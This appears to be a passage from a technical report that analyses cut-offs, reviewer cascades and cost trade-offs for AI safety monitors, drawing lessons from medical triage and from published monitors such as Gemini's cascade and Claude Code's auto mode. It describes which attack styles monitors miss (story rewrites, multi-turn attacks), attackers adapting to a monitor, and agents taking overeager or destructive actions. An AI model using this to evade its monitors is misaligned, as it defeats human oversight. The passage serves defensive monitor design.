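The original monitor is better on both accuracy measures. At the costs in the running example, though, the second monitor is better with a single cut-off, because it catches almost as much harm with a fifth of the false blocks. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the original is much better. A single accuracy measure would rank the two monitors the same way in both cases.

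*Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* notes that the area under the curve depends mostly on false-positive rates too high for any practical screening test. Flores and colleagues describe another problem, which the statistician David Hand identified in 2009. For a calibrated model, the area is equivalent to an average loss in which the model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. Comparing two models by area therefore treats a miss as more serious for one model than for the other.

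Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate avoids that problem by fixing one point on the curve. This measure is useful if 1% is a hard limit on false blocks. Otherwise, using it means evaluating a monitor at a cost ratio that nobody chose, which is about 83 in the running example.

Plain accuracy corresponds to net benefit at a threshold of 50%, where a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. More than half of the papers at two of the conferences reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score.

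### Decision curves for AI monitors

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a decision curve for an AI safety monitor. Among the closest work, *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), which concerns medical agents, lists Vickers and Elkin's paper on the method among its references. Turan addresses the same trade-offs by treating human attention as a budget that an agent's guard draws on, and plots a curve of the guard's quality, but not of its net benefit across cost ratios.

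Developers more often choose cut-offs by accuracy or by a limit on errors than by net benefit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set a monitor's alarm threshold by risk control. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two cut-offs for its guard models, one that maximises sensitivity plus specificity and a "pessimistic" one at the lowest score of any known harmful item. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, warned against confusing the first kind of criterion, which measures accuracy, with usefulness. In the running example, the first cut-off would be 1.5, with a net benefit of 27. With 100 known harmful items, the second would typically be about 0.5, with a net benefit of around −200.

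Benchmarks rarely supply the information needed for a fuller comparison. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia tested 28 systems from 17 providers and observed that earlier benchmarks often left out cost and delay. An operator would also need the prevalence in their own traffic and a range of cost ratios.

Even so, two published error rates are enough for a rough curve. Anthropic's Claude Code monitor flagged 83% of the harmful actions in its test and 0.4% of the benign ones. If one action in 1,000 were harmful and every flag were a final block, the monitor's net benefit per 100,000 actions would be 43 if a miss were 10 times as bad as a false block, 79 if it were 100 times as bad and 83 if it were 1,000 times as bad. The monitor would beat both blocking nothing and blocking everything at ratios between about 5 and 5,900. However, the 83% comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate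 could plausibly be as low as 70%, which would reduce the net benefit at a ratio of 100 from 79 to 66.

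## What happened when medicine used three-way triage

Decision curves rank rules on the assumption that people follow them. Medicine has evidence on whether people do, and on what happens to patients in the middle group. Hospitals have used a blood test for heart attacks to sort tens of thousands of patients into three groups, and breast-screening programmes have used AI scores in a similar way. Researchers have also studied a three-way blood test for Alzheimer's disease, but mostly its accuracy rather than its effect on patients.

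### Troponin and suspected heart attacks

Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Laboratories can now measure very low levels of it, so doctors can often rule out a heart attack within an hour or two of a patient's arrival. The European Society of Cardiology recommends a rule based on a first reading and the change over the next hour. *Late Outcomes of the RAPID-TnT Randomized Controlled Trial* (Lambrakis, Papendick and colleagues, 2021) gives the version that Australian hospitals tested.

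| Group | First reading (nanograms per litre) | Change over one hour | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out | Below 5, more than 3 hours after symptoms began | Not needed | Send home |
| Rule out | 12 or less | Less than 3 | Send home |
| Observe | 12 or less | 3 to 4 | Repeat the test |
| Observe | 13 to 51 | Less than 5 | Repeat the test |
| Rule in | 52 or more | Any | Admit |
| Rule in | Any | 5 or more | Admit |

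The one-hour rule is very good at clearing patients. Chiang, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of the European Society of Cardiology ... Algorithms*, pooled data on 30,066 patients from 20 groups and found that the rule caught 99.1% of heart attacks. Of the patients it cleared, 99.8% were not having a heart attack.

Three-way triage is much less reliable for ruling heart attacks in than for ruling them out. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction* (Chapman and Mills, 2020) discusses an earlier analysis of 11,014 patients, in which only 51% of the patients ruled in with one manufacturer's test had a heart attack, compared with 73% for another's. The observe group made up between 22% and 37% of patients, depending on the hospital and the test. It made up 40% of the 407 patients in *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms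 for myocardial infarction in the emergency department*.

Doctors in the earlier analysis were not following the rule, so those results show its accuracy but not its effects. The RAPID-TnT trial tested the rule in use at four emergency departments in Adelaide. In *A Randomized Trial of a 1-Hour Troponin T Protocol in Suspected Acute Coronary Syndromes*, Chew, Lambrakis and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 3,378 patients to the one-hour rule or the usual three-hour protocol. Under the usual protocol, the laboratory did not give doctors exact readings of 29 or lower.

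Doctors using the rule sent 45.1% of patients home from the emergency department, compared with 32.3% under the usual protocol, and the median stay was 4.6 hours instead of 5.6. In each group, 1.0% of patients died or had a heart attack within 30 days.

The one-year results were less reassuring. Lambrakis and colleagues found that 5.0% of patients under the one-hour rule had died or had a heart attack, compared with 3.8% under the usual protocol, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among patients with first readings of 29 or lower, the only ones for whom the protocols gave doctors different information, the figures were 3.7% and 2.3%. That gap is statistically significant, but the researchers treat it as exploratory and think it may be due to chance.

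If the harm is real, the most likely cause is how doctors responded to the new information. They ordered fewer stress tests and more invasive examinations of the heart's arteries. Lambrakis and colleagues suggest that some higher-risk patients may have missed a stress test that would have helped them.

The next table shows what happened to the patients under the one-hour rule whose first reading was 29 or lower.

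| Group | Patients | Median stay | Died or had a heart attack within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out | 1,182 | 4.6 hours | 2.2% |
| Observe | 270 | 9.9 hours | 9.6% |
| Rule in | 42 | 29.2 hours | 7% |

The observe group contained 18% of these patients but 26 of the 55 who died or had a heart attack. Doctors sent 29% of the observe group home from the emergency department. Chapman and Mills report a similar pattern in the pooled data. Within a year, 8.1% of observed patients died or had a serious heart problem, close to the 10% among those ruled in. In *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone*, a study of 961 observed patients at Heidelberg University Hospital, 7.2% had a heart attack and 5.1% died within a year.

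Many patients under observation were ill with something other than a heart attack. In RAPID-TnT, more than a quarter of them later returned to hospital with signs of long-term heart damage. The test was set up only to detect heart attacks, so a negative result did not mean that the patient was well.

A larger trial, HiSTORIC, covered 31,492 patients whose first reading was in the normal range, at seven Scottish hospitals. The hospitals switched to a faster rule at randomly assigned times. Under this rule, doctors could rule out a heart attack immediately if the reading was below 5, and otherwise retested the patient three hours after arrival. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin on Presentation to Rule Out Myocardial Infarction* (Anand, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reported that the average stay fell from 10.1 hours to 6.8 and that the share of patients who went home without being admitted rose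 from 50% to 71%.

Safety was harder to establish because only 113 patients had a heart attack or died of heart disease within 30 days of discharge (0.4% before the switch and 0.3% after it). The main analysis adjusted for season and trends over time, and estimated that the switch roughly doubled the odds of these events. It could not rule out an increase of 0.5 percentage points, the limit the researchers had set in advance. A second analysis compared matching calendar periods without those adjustments and estimated that the odds had halved. By one year, the main analysis found practically no difference.

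Stays shortened the most for the middle group. *Safety of Using Risk Stratification Along With High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin in the Emergency Department* (2025) divides the HiSTORIC patients by their first reading. The middle group, with readings between 5 and the top of the normal range, made up 45% of patients. Their average stay fell by 4.8 hours, compared with 2.2 hours for patients below 5. Doctors sent home 55% of the middle group, up from 36% before the switch. Of those sent home, 2.4% had a heart attack or died of heart disease within a year, down from 3.4%.

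One possible reason this middle group fared better than Adelaide's is that the Scottish rule gave doctors a way to resolve these cases. If the second reading was still normal and had barely changed, they could rule out a heart attack. The Adelaide rule recommended another test but left later investigations to each doctor's judgement. The groups also differ, since HiSTORIC excluded everyone with a raised first reading.

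Hospitals do not always act on a faster answer. *Health Care Resource Utilization for Patients With Suspected Myocardial Infarction* reports a trial of 32,608 American patients in which a one-hour rule shortened stays and reduced heart tests but did not change the share of patients doctors sent home. Even in Scotland, staff followed all three main parts of the rule for only 69% of patients.

Three-way triage shortened many patients' hospital stays, but neither RAPID-TnT nor HiSTORIC showed that it prevented heart attacks or deaths. Preventing them may require better treatment for the middle group. Cranley, Thokala and colleagues describe a trial, TARGET-CTCA, designed to test whether a scan of the heart's arteries helps patients with intermediate readings after doctors have ruled out a heart attack.

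### P-tau217 and Alzheimer's disease

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid builds up in the brain. Before prescribing drugs that remove it, doctors have to confirm that it is there, usually with an expensive brain scan or a spinal fluid test. The blood level of p-tau217, a form of another protein called tau, rises when amyloid is present.

In *A two-step workflow based on plasma p-tau217 to screen for amyloid β positivity*, Brum, Cullen and colleagues (2023) studied 348 patients with mild memory or thinking problems, 61% of whom had amyloid on a brain scan. They estimated each patient's probability of having amyloid from p-tau217, age and a genetic risk factor. They then set two cut-offs by Greiner's method, with equal targets for sensitivity and specificity, and assumed that only patients between the cut-offs would have a spinal-fluid test.

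| Sensitivity and specificity targets | Middle group | Low-risk patients who had amyloid | High-risk patients who did not | Overall accuracy after the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.5% | 18.0% | 7.8% | 88.2% |
| 95% | 29.0% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 90.5% |
| 97.5% | 41.1% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 92.0% |

Moving from the loosest targets to the strictest would add 96 spinal-fluid tests and about 13 correct results, or about seven tests per additional correct result. The gain is modest partly because the spinal-fluid test also makes mistakes. With the 95% targets, the published figures imply that it detected amyloid in 92% of the middle-group patients who had it, but correctly ruled it out in only 78% of those who did not.

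These results probably overstate how well the method works a little, because Brum and colleagues set the cut-offs using the same 348 patients. They also tried the cut-offs on 84 Canadian patients whose blood had been measured with a different version of the test. To make the readings comparable, they expressed each one as a distance from the average for healthy people at the same centre. Accuracy was 89.3%, and 32% of the patients would have needed a second test.

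The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease in May 2025. The test, Fujirebio's Lumipulse, measures the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid and has an official indeterminate range. The agency reported that fewer than 20% of the 499 patients in the supporting study had an indeterminate result. A scan or spinal-fluid test confirmed 91.7% of the positive results and 97.3% of the negative ones.

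The middle group can be much larger when a different population takes a similar test. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Plasma p-tau217 for Detecting Pathological Cerebrospinal Fluid Changes in Cognitively Unimpaired Subjects* applied the two-step method to 209 people without symptoms. With targets of 90%, 56% fell in the middle group, about four times the share among Brum's patients. Of the 53 people in the high-risk group, 15 did not have amyloid.

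*Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 to Identify Preclinical Alzheimer Disease* evaluates a different arrangement for people without symptoms, in which everyone with a positive blood test then gets a scan or a spinal-fluid test. There are only two groups, which correspond to pass and escalate. This arrangement suits conditions too rare for doctors to trust a positive result by itself.

It is still unclear whether any of this helps patients. Brum and colleagues calculated how many spinal-fluid tests doctors could avoid, but no doctor in their study used the blood test to make decisions. They did not measure whether patients would be treated sooner or do better as a result.

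### AI scores in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which breast scans needed the usual two radiologists. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas, so the trial cannot separate the effect of triage from the effect of that help.

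The workload fell by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. In an interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

A better measure of safety is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years if no further scan is planned. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, in a trial of nearly 106,000 women. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, with a plausible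 range from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. AI-supported reading was therefore safe by the trial's standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so the extra detections alone would have raised it to about 78% if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000.

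For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers, but only 0.2 fewer cancers appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The interval-cancer results are consistent with that view but do not prove it.

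The German PRAIM study comes closer to using three zones. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed scans from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI software.

| AI output | Share of scans | What the radiologist saw |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56.7% | A "normal" label before reading the scan |
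| No label | 41.8% | Nothing |
| Safety net | 1.5% | An alert, but only after judging the scan unsuspicious |

The "normal" label resembles a pass, although radiologists still read these scans. The safety net resembles escalation, because the alert prompted the radiologist to look again, and the radiologist still made the decision.

Among the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the AI software, the safety net produced 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of the cancers found in this group. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

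Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans in this group that the software had labelled normal, or about one per 7,700 scans. To find them, they called back 1,905 women for further tests, about 95 per cancer, compared with about six per cancer among the other scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans labelled normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and radiologists would have called back 15% fewer women.

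That calculation includes only the cancers that radiologists noticed. They knew what the software had concluded, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on an unlabelled one. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed would appear only later, as an interval cancer, and the study had not yet followed the women for long enough to count those.

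The study's main result was a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Slightly fewer women were called back with AI. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for scans it had already labelled normal. Without a statistical correction for this, the increase is about 8%. The correction passed several checks, including a simulated comparison in which the AI had no effect, but a randomised trial would have made it unnecessary.

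The one additional cancer found per 1,000 women included about 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. When a new AI monitor catches more harm, the additional catches may likewise be mostly minor violations near the boundary of the policy, so operators should check how severe they are.

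### How monitored items differ from patients

The next table compares the three medical uses with the running example.

| Use | Share with the condition | Middle group | What follows a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin, one-hour rule | 2% to 32% | 22% to 40% | Admission and further tests |
| P-tau217, patients with symptoms | 61% | 14% to 41% | Amyloid counts as confirmed |
| Breast scans, PRAIM | 0.6% | 42% | A radiologist looks again |
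| Running example | 0.1% | 4% | Block |

In medicine, a high score confirms a condition only where the condition is very common. With Brum's 95% targets, a high-risk result multiplies the odds of amyloid by 13. Among the memory-clinic patients, 95% of high-risk results were correct, but only about 1.3% would be correct if one person in 1,000 had amyloid.

Of the three, breast cancer is the closest to misuse in rarity, and breast screening software never decides alone that a woman needs further tests. The running example can block items automatically because a false block carries a loss of only 10 units. For actions that do more harm when mistaken, such as closing an account, the screening programmes are a better model, and a high score should lead to a review.

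Patients also have no reason to defeat the test. A troponin cut-off of 5 works as well after ten years as when it was set, provided the laboratory still measures the same thing. Attackers, however, can learn what a monitor flags and change their wording. If harmful items in the running example came to score 1 point lower on average while the cut-offs stayed at 1.71 and 2.75, the system would let through 46 of every 100 harmful items instead of 16.

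Doctors get another chance to find a missed heart problem if the patient returns in pain, but an attacker who returns after a block gets another chance to evade the monitor. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in five attempts 58% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why an operator should count blocked attempts by account as well as by item.

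Medicine can also find out later whether a decision was right. In RAPID-TnT, at least two cardiologists judged each possible heart attack without knowing which protocol the patient had followed, and a third settled disagreements. Missed breast cancers usually grow until somebody notices them. But a harmful answer that a monitor passes may never be discovered, because the damage happens elsewhere and the victim may not know that an AI model was involved. A miss rate based on complaints or investigations, the monitoring equivalent of the interval cancer rate, will therefore be far too low.

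The fourth difference is the kind of follow-up test available. Doctors can usually obtain new evidence, such as spinal fluid or an image of the arteries, while a monitor's reviewer often has only the text that the monitor scored. This difference is smaller than it looks, because better tests are also less accurate in the middle group. The spinal-fluid test's specificity in that group was 78%, well below the 95% assumed for the reviewer in the running example. An operator should therefore measure a reviewer's accuracy on escalated items rather than on a general sample.

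Doctors using troponin tests can also wait an hour and measure again, because a heart attack changes the reading over time. Some monitors could do the same with agents, whose later actions provide new evidence, though not with a single prompt, which stays the same. If the next few actions are easy to undo, an operator could let the agent continue under closer watch and decide once there is more evidence. This would be unsafe before an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

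### Which lessons still apply to monitors

Risk is high in troponin's observe group because people are placed there for worse-than-average results, and clearing them removes only part of that risk. This is true however common the condition is and whether or not anyone is trying to cheat. In the running example, the reviewer clears about 3,860 escalated items a day, of which six are harmful. A cleared item is therefore about 15 times as likely to be harmful as one the monitor passed by itself. Operators should keep a record of cleared items and then look more closely at the accounts they came from, within their privacy rules.

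The trials also suggest that a middle group needs a clear rule for how cases leave it. A doctor told to "observe" a patient knows what to do for the next few hours but not what to do if the next result is unclear too. A monitor's operator should decide in advance what happens when a reviewer can't reach a verdict or doesn't answer in time. Otherwise, each reviewer will make up a rule, and the costs used to set the cut-offs will no longer match what the system does.

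PRAIM's 95 callbacks per cancer are a reason not to review everything for safety's sake. If the reviewer in the running example also checked the roughly 95,500 items that the monitor passes each day, they would catch about eight more harmful items and wrongly block about 4,800 benign ones. At the stated costs, the extra false blocks and reviews would total about 143,000 units, while the harm prevented would be about 8,000 units. The case for a small random audit of passed items is different, because the audit is meant to measure what the monitor misses.

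The size of the undecided zone does not transfer from one setting to another. With different versions of the p-tau217 test, the same 90% targets left 13.5% of one group undecided and 56% of another. A supplier's figure for how many items its monitor escalates is therefore a weak basis for deciding how many reviewers to hire. PRAIM shows that a forecast can work with suitable data. The software's developers set its cut-offs on past German scans, aiming to label 60% as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. The actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%.

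Cut-offs may also need to change whenever the model does. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the software used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. An update can therefore improve results on the cases people already catch without improving them on the cases people miss. An operator who tests a new monitor only on attacks that the old system caught would not find out whether it detects more of the attacks that the old system missed.

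Brum's method of rescaling results can correct for a new version of a monitor that shifts every score. When harm is rare, nearly all traffic is benign, so an operator can measure the average and spread of benign scores without labelling anything. If the new version adds 0.3 to every score, expressing scores as distances from the benign average makes the old cut-offs work again. The operator still needs labelled examples of harm to check whether harmful items have moved closer to benign ones.

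Finally, an operator needs separate evidence that triage saves work and that it is safe, because the first is much easier to obtain. Both troponin trials clearly showed shorter stays, but HiSTORIC recorded only 113 early heart attacks and deaths, too few to settle whether the faster rule was safe at 30 days. The system in the running example lets through 113 harmful items in about a week, but its operator would learn only of those that somebody reported or an audit found.

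## Escalating to a second model

A large language model can act as the reviewer for escalated items, but running it on every item is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which costs about 25% more to run when a smaller model filters its traffic. Developers therefore build *cascades*, in which a cheap monitor scores everything and sends some items on to a costlier model. The average cost per item is

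cost of first stage + share of items sent on × cost of second stage

If the first stage costs 0.1% as much per item as the second and sends on 4.1% of items, as in the running example, the cascade costs 4.2% as much as running the second stage on everything, a 24-fold saving. In tests on requests for help with biological weapons, Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost more than tenfold without losing much accuracy.

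### Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described a cascade in which a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies the prompts that score between the two cut-offs on their cyberattack probe.

Kramár and colleagues chose cut-offs that minimise a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions, such as how a past data breach happened.

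These weights apply to error rates, not to single errors, so they don't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, one percentage point of false alarms is 999 items a day in the running example, and one percentage point of misses is one item. Weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses then make a miss as bad as about 100 false blocks, which is also the ratio in the running example. If only one item in 10,000 were harmful, the same weights would make a miss as bad as about 1,000 false blocks. An operator who copies the weights without knowing the prevalence can't tell how many false blocks they treat as equal to one miss.

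An earlier version of the metric gave misses a weight of 1, but Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because the classifiers missed too many attacks. With the new weights, their preferred probe missed 9% of short attack prompts instead of 17%, but raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.2%.

The paper's method for finding the two cut-offs starts by sending every prompt to the language model. It then hands prompts back to the probe from both ends of the score range, passing the lowest-scoring ones and flagging the highest-scoring ones. Each step uses the end where the probe adds the least error for each model call saved. This produces a curve of the lowest error the method can reach at each level of spending. The paper also describes a simpler rule, which sends the language model every prompt that scores within a set distance either side of a single cut-off,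 but this rule ignores the difference in how harmful misses and false alarms are.

Deferring about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either stage achieved alone. The separate results help to explain why.

| Error | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, short benign security questions | 7% | 14% |
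| Misses, short attacks | 9% | 9% |
| Misses, attacks in long prompts | 3% | 6% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 26% | 14% |
| Misses, known tricks for evading safeguards | 2% | 9% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 42% | 21% |
| Weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The probe and the language model are each better at some kinds of prompt. The language model can therefore correct many of the probe's uncertain classifications, but it would also overturn some of the confident, correct ones. Beyond a certain point, deferring more prompts to the language model raised the cascade's error.

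The running example shows the same effect. Without a reviewer, errors cause a loss of 34,900 units a day. If reviews used no resources, escalating the 8,700 items where the reviewer does better than the monitor would reduce the loss to about 19,200. Escalating all 100,000 items would raise it to about 70,000, because the reviewer would wrongly block 5% of all benign traffic.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The cascade that defers 8% of prompts probably didn't achieve that saving. If all prompts cost the same to check, deferring 8% would cut the cost at most about 12-fold, and a 50-fold cut would mean deferring about 2%. An appendix gives the share deferred at the lowest-error point as about 3%, which matches neither figure. The test prompts also include far more attacks than live traffic does, so an operator should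 expect to defer a different share in practice.

The cascades' confidence intervals are wide, and most of them overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from training the probe. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Training another 100 might have produced a better or worse probe. The saving is therefore much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

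### Deferring the items nearest the median

McKenzie and colleagues defer a fixed share of items, those with probe scores nearest the median, to a language model and average the two models' scores. An operator can track the median from recent scores without labelling anything. The researchers also tried deferring the items with the highest or lowest scores, and replacing the probe's score with the language model's or taking the larger of the two, but deferring items near the median and averaging the scores worked most consistently.

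Deferring 40% of items to a version of Llama 8B trained for the task gave the same area under the ROC curve as running that model on every item. Some models that did worse than the probe still improved the combined result. Adding the probe to Llama 70B, the strongest model, did not improve accuracy, but the cascade came close to Llama 70B's performance with much less computation. One weak model, a prompted Gemma 1B, made the results much worse.

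Averaging helps because two monitors that make different mistakes partly cancel each other's errors. Suppose each score separates harmful from benign items by d standard deviations, and the random errors in the two scores have a correlation of ρ. The average then separates them by

d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

If d is 2, each monitor has an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. The average of their scores has an area of 0.98 if the errors are independent, 0.95 if their correlation is 0.5, and still 0.92 if they are identical.

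When harm is rare, the median score falls among clearly benign items. In the running example, a deferred band around the median would have to include 91% of all traffic to reach the lower cut-off of 1.71, and more than 99% to cover the whole indeterminate zone. The highest-scoring 4.4% of items include 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Deferring the highest scores is therefore much better here, although McKenzie and colleagues found it less consistent on balanced data.

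### Auto mode's single cut-off

A cascade that defers every item above a certain score has a lower cut-off but no upper one. Auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic described in March 2026, works this way. Read-only actions and file edits inside the project run unchecked. For riskier actions, such as commands to the operating system, a language model first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same text again, reasons step by step, and makes a final decision.

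| | Benign actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged. It therefore removes most false alarms but adds misses, and it cannot catch dangerous actions that the first stage passed.

In 100,000 checked actions, 100 of them dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 8,090 false blocks but release about 10 more dangerous actions. Leaving aside its running cost, the second stage is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. A false block in Claude Code usually does little harm, because the agent gets the reason and tries another way. If an action could destroy a company's data, a miss could well be more than 780 times as bad, and blocking on the first stage's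 verdict would then be better.

### The second stage as a reviewer

The published rates also show how accurate the second stage is on the items it receives. The first stage flags 93.4% of overeager actions and the full system blocks 83%, so the second stage blocks 83/93.4, or 89%, of the overeager actions it receives. It receives 8.5% of benign actions and blocks 0.4%, so it clears 8.1/8.5, or 95%, of the benign actions it receives. This is slightly better than the reviewer in the running example, who catches 80% and clears 95%, though the 89% is based on only 52 actions. The second stage also blocks 96% of the synthetic data leaks it receives.

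| Reviewer | Cost of a review | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 | 0.19% | 4.1% |
| Auto mode's second stage | 1 | 0.17% | 7.1% |
| Auto mode's second stage | 0.01 | 0.05% | 7.9% |

The last row is more realistic for a model, since a second reading costs far less than a person's time. Anthropic's second stage needs especially little extra computation because it can reuse nearly all the computation that the first stage did to read the text. Cheaper reviews reduce the lower threshold but hardly move the upper one, so the system should escalate more items that are probably benign.

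These thresholds can also show whether auto mode is right to escalate every flag. A flag from the first stage has a likelihood ratio of 93.4/8.5, or 11. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, a flagged action has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, which is inside the zone in all three rows. With a review cost of 1, escalating flags has the lowest expected cost when between one action in 6,600 and one in 150 is dangerous. If dangerous actions were rarer, the system should let flagged actions run, and if they were more common, it should block flagged actions without escalating them.

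A yes-or-no first stage has no upper cut-off, so it treats all flags alike, even though some are much more certain than others. The next table shows what this would cost in the running example, where the best single cut-off without a reviewer costs 34,900 a day.

| Reviewer, at a cost of 1 per review | Lower cut-off only | Both cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 34,500 | 25,000 |
| Auto mode's second stage | 26,400 | 21,900 |

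Without the upper cut-off, the weaker reviewer adds almost no benefit, because it releases a fifth of the most obviously harmful items. Cunningham and colleagues also used a single cut-off, but suggest that a first stage could sort items into harmless, harmful and unsure. A model that answers yes or no can support this if the operator compares the likelihoods of the two answers, as McKenzie and colleagues did, and uses the result as a score.

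### Newer figures for auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in a study that also tested people. Separately, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the system, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Neither set of figures separates the two stages, so the calculation above still depends on the March numbers.

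Independent tests found much higher miss rates on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The miss rate was 81% across 253 actions that changed something. Because the requests were ambiguous by design, this is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work, but it does show that a second stage's accuracy on one kind of action may not carry over to another.

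### Why shared blind spots reduce the gain

If the two stages find the same items difficult, the reviewer will do worse on escalated items than the cost formulas assume.

Suppose the reviewer in the running example still catches 80% of all harmful items, but catches 95% of those scoring above 2.75 and only 58% of the rest. The monitor already blocks the items scoring above 2.75, so the reviewer sees only the harder ones and releases 13 harmful items a day instead of 6. This raises the daily cost from 25,000 to about 31,800. Recalculating the cut-offs for a reviewer that catches 58% reduces the cost to about 30,400. Even then, the reviewer saves less than half of the 9,900 units a day that an independent reviewer would save, because it tends to miss the same harmful items as the monitor.

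A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger model when the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues sometimes saw this even though their first stage could only pass items or escalate them. They think the first stage passed many harmless items that the stronger model would have flagged, but few harmful ones that it would have caught. Attackers who adapt to the system may erase this advantage, because any harmful item that the first stage passes never reaches the second.

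The Gemini cascade has some of this variety. Its probe reads a model's internal activations and its second stage reads the text, and the two differ in which attacks they miss. Auto mode has less, because the same model reads the same text twice and only the final instruction changes. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the monitor to approve an action, and the tool output because it may contain planted instructions. As a result, neither stage can check, for example, whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up.

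An operator can measure how often both stages miss the same harmful items by running both on one labelled set. If the first stage misses 6.6% and the second would miss 11%, both would miss only 0.7% if their misses were independent. The actual overlap can't be calculated from Anthropic's published rates, because the second stage never ran on the actions that the first one passed.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a blind spot that is likely common to every monitor that reads only text. A command such as "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project's files contain, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

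Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changes, and gives a language model a short report before the change becomes permanent. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode, and in 6.9% when Caper made the decision in the same program. They ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 62.7% doesn't measure the version that Anthropic deploys.

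They also varied what Caper's approving model could read.

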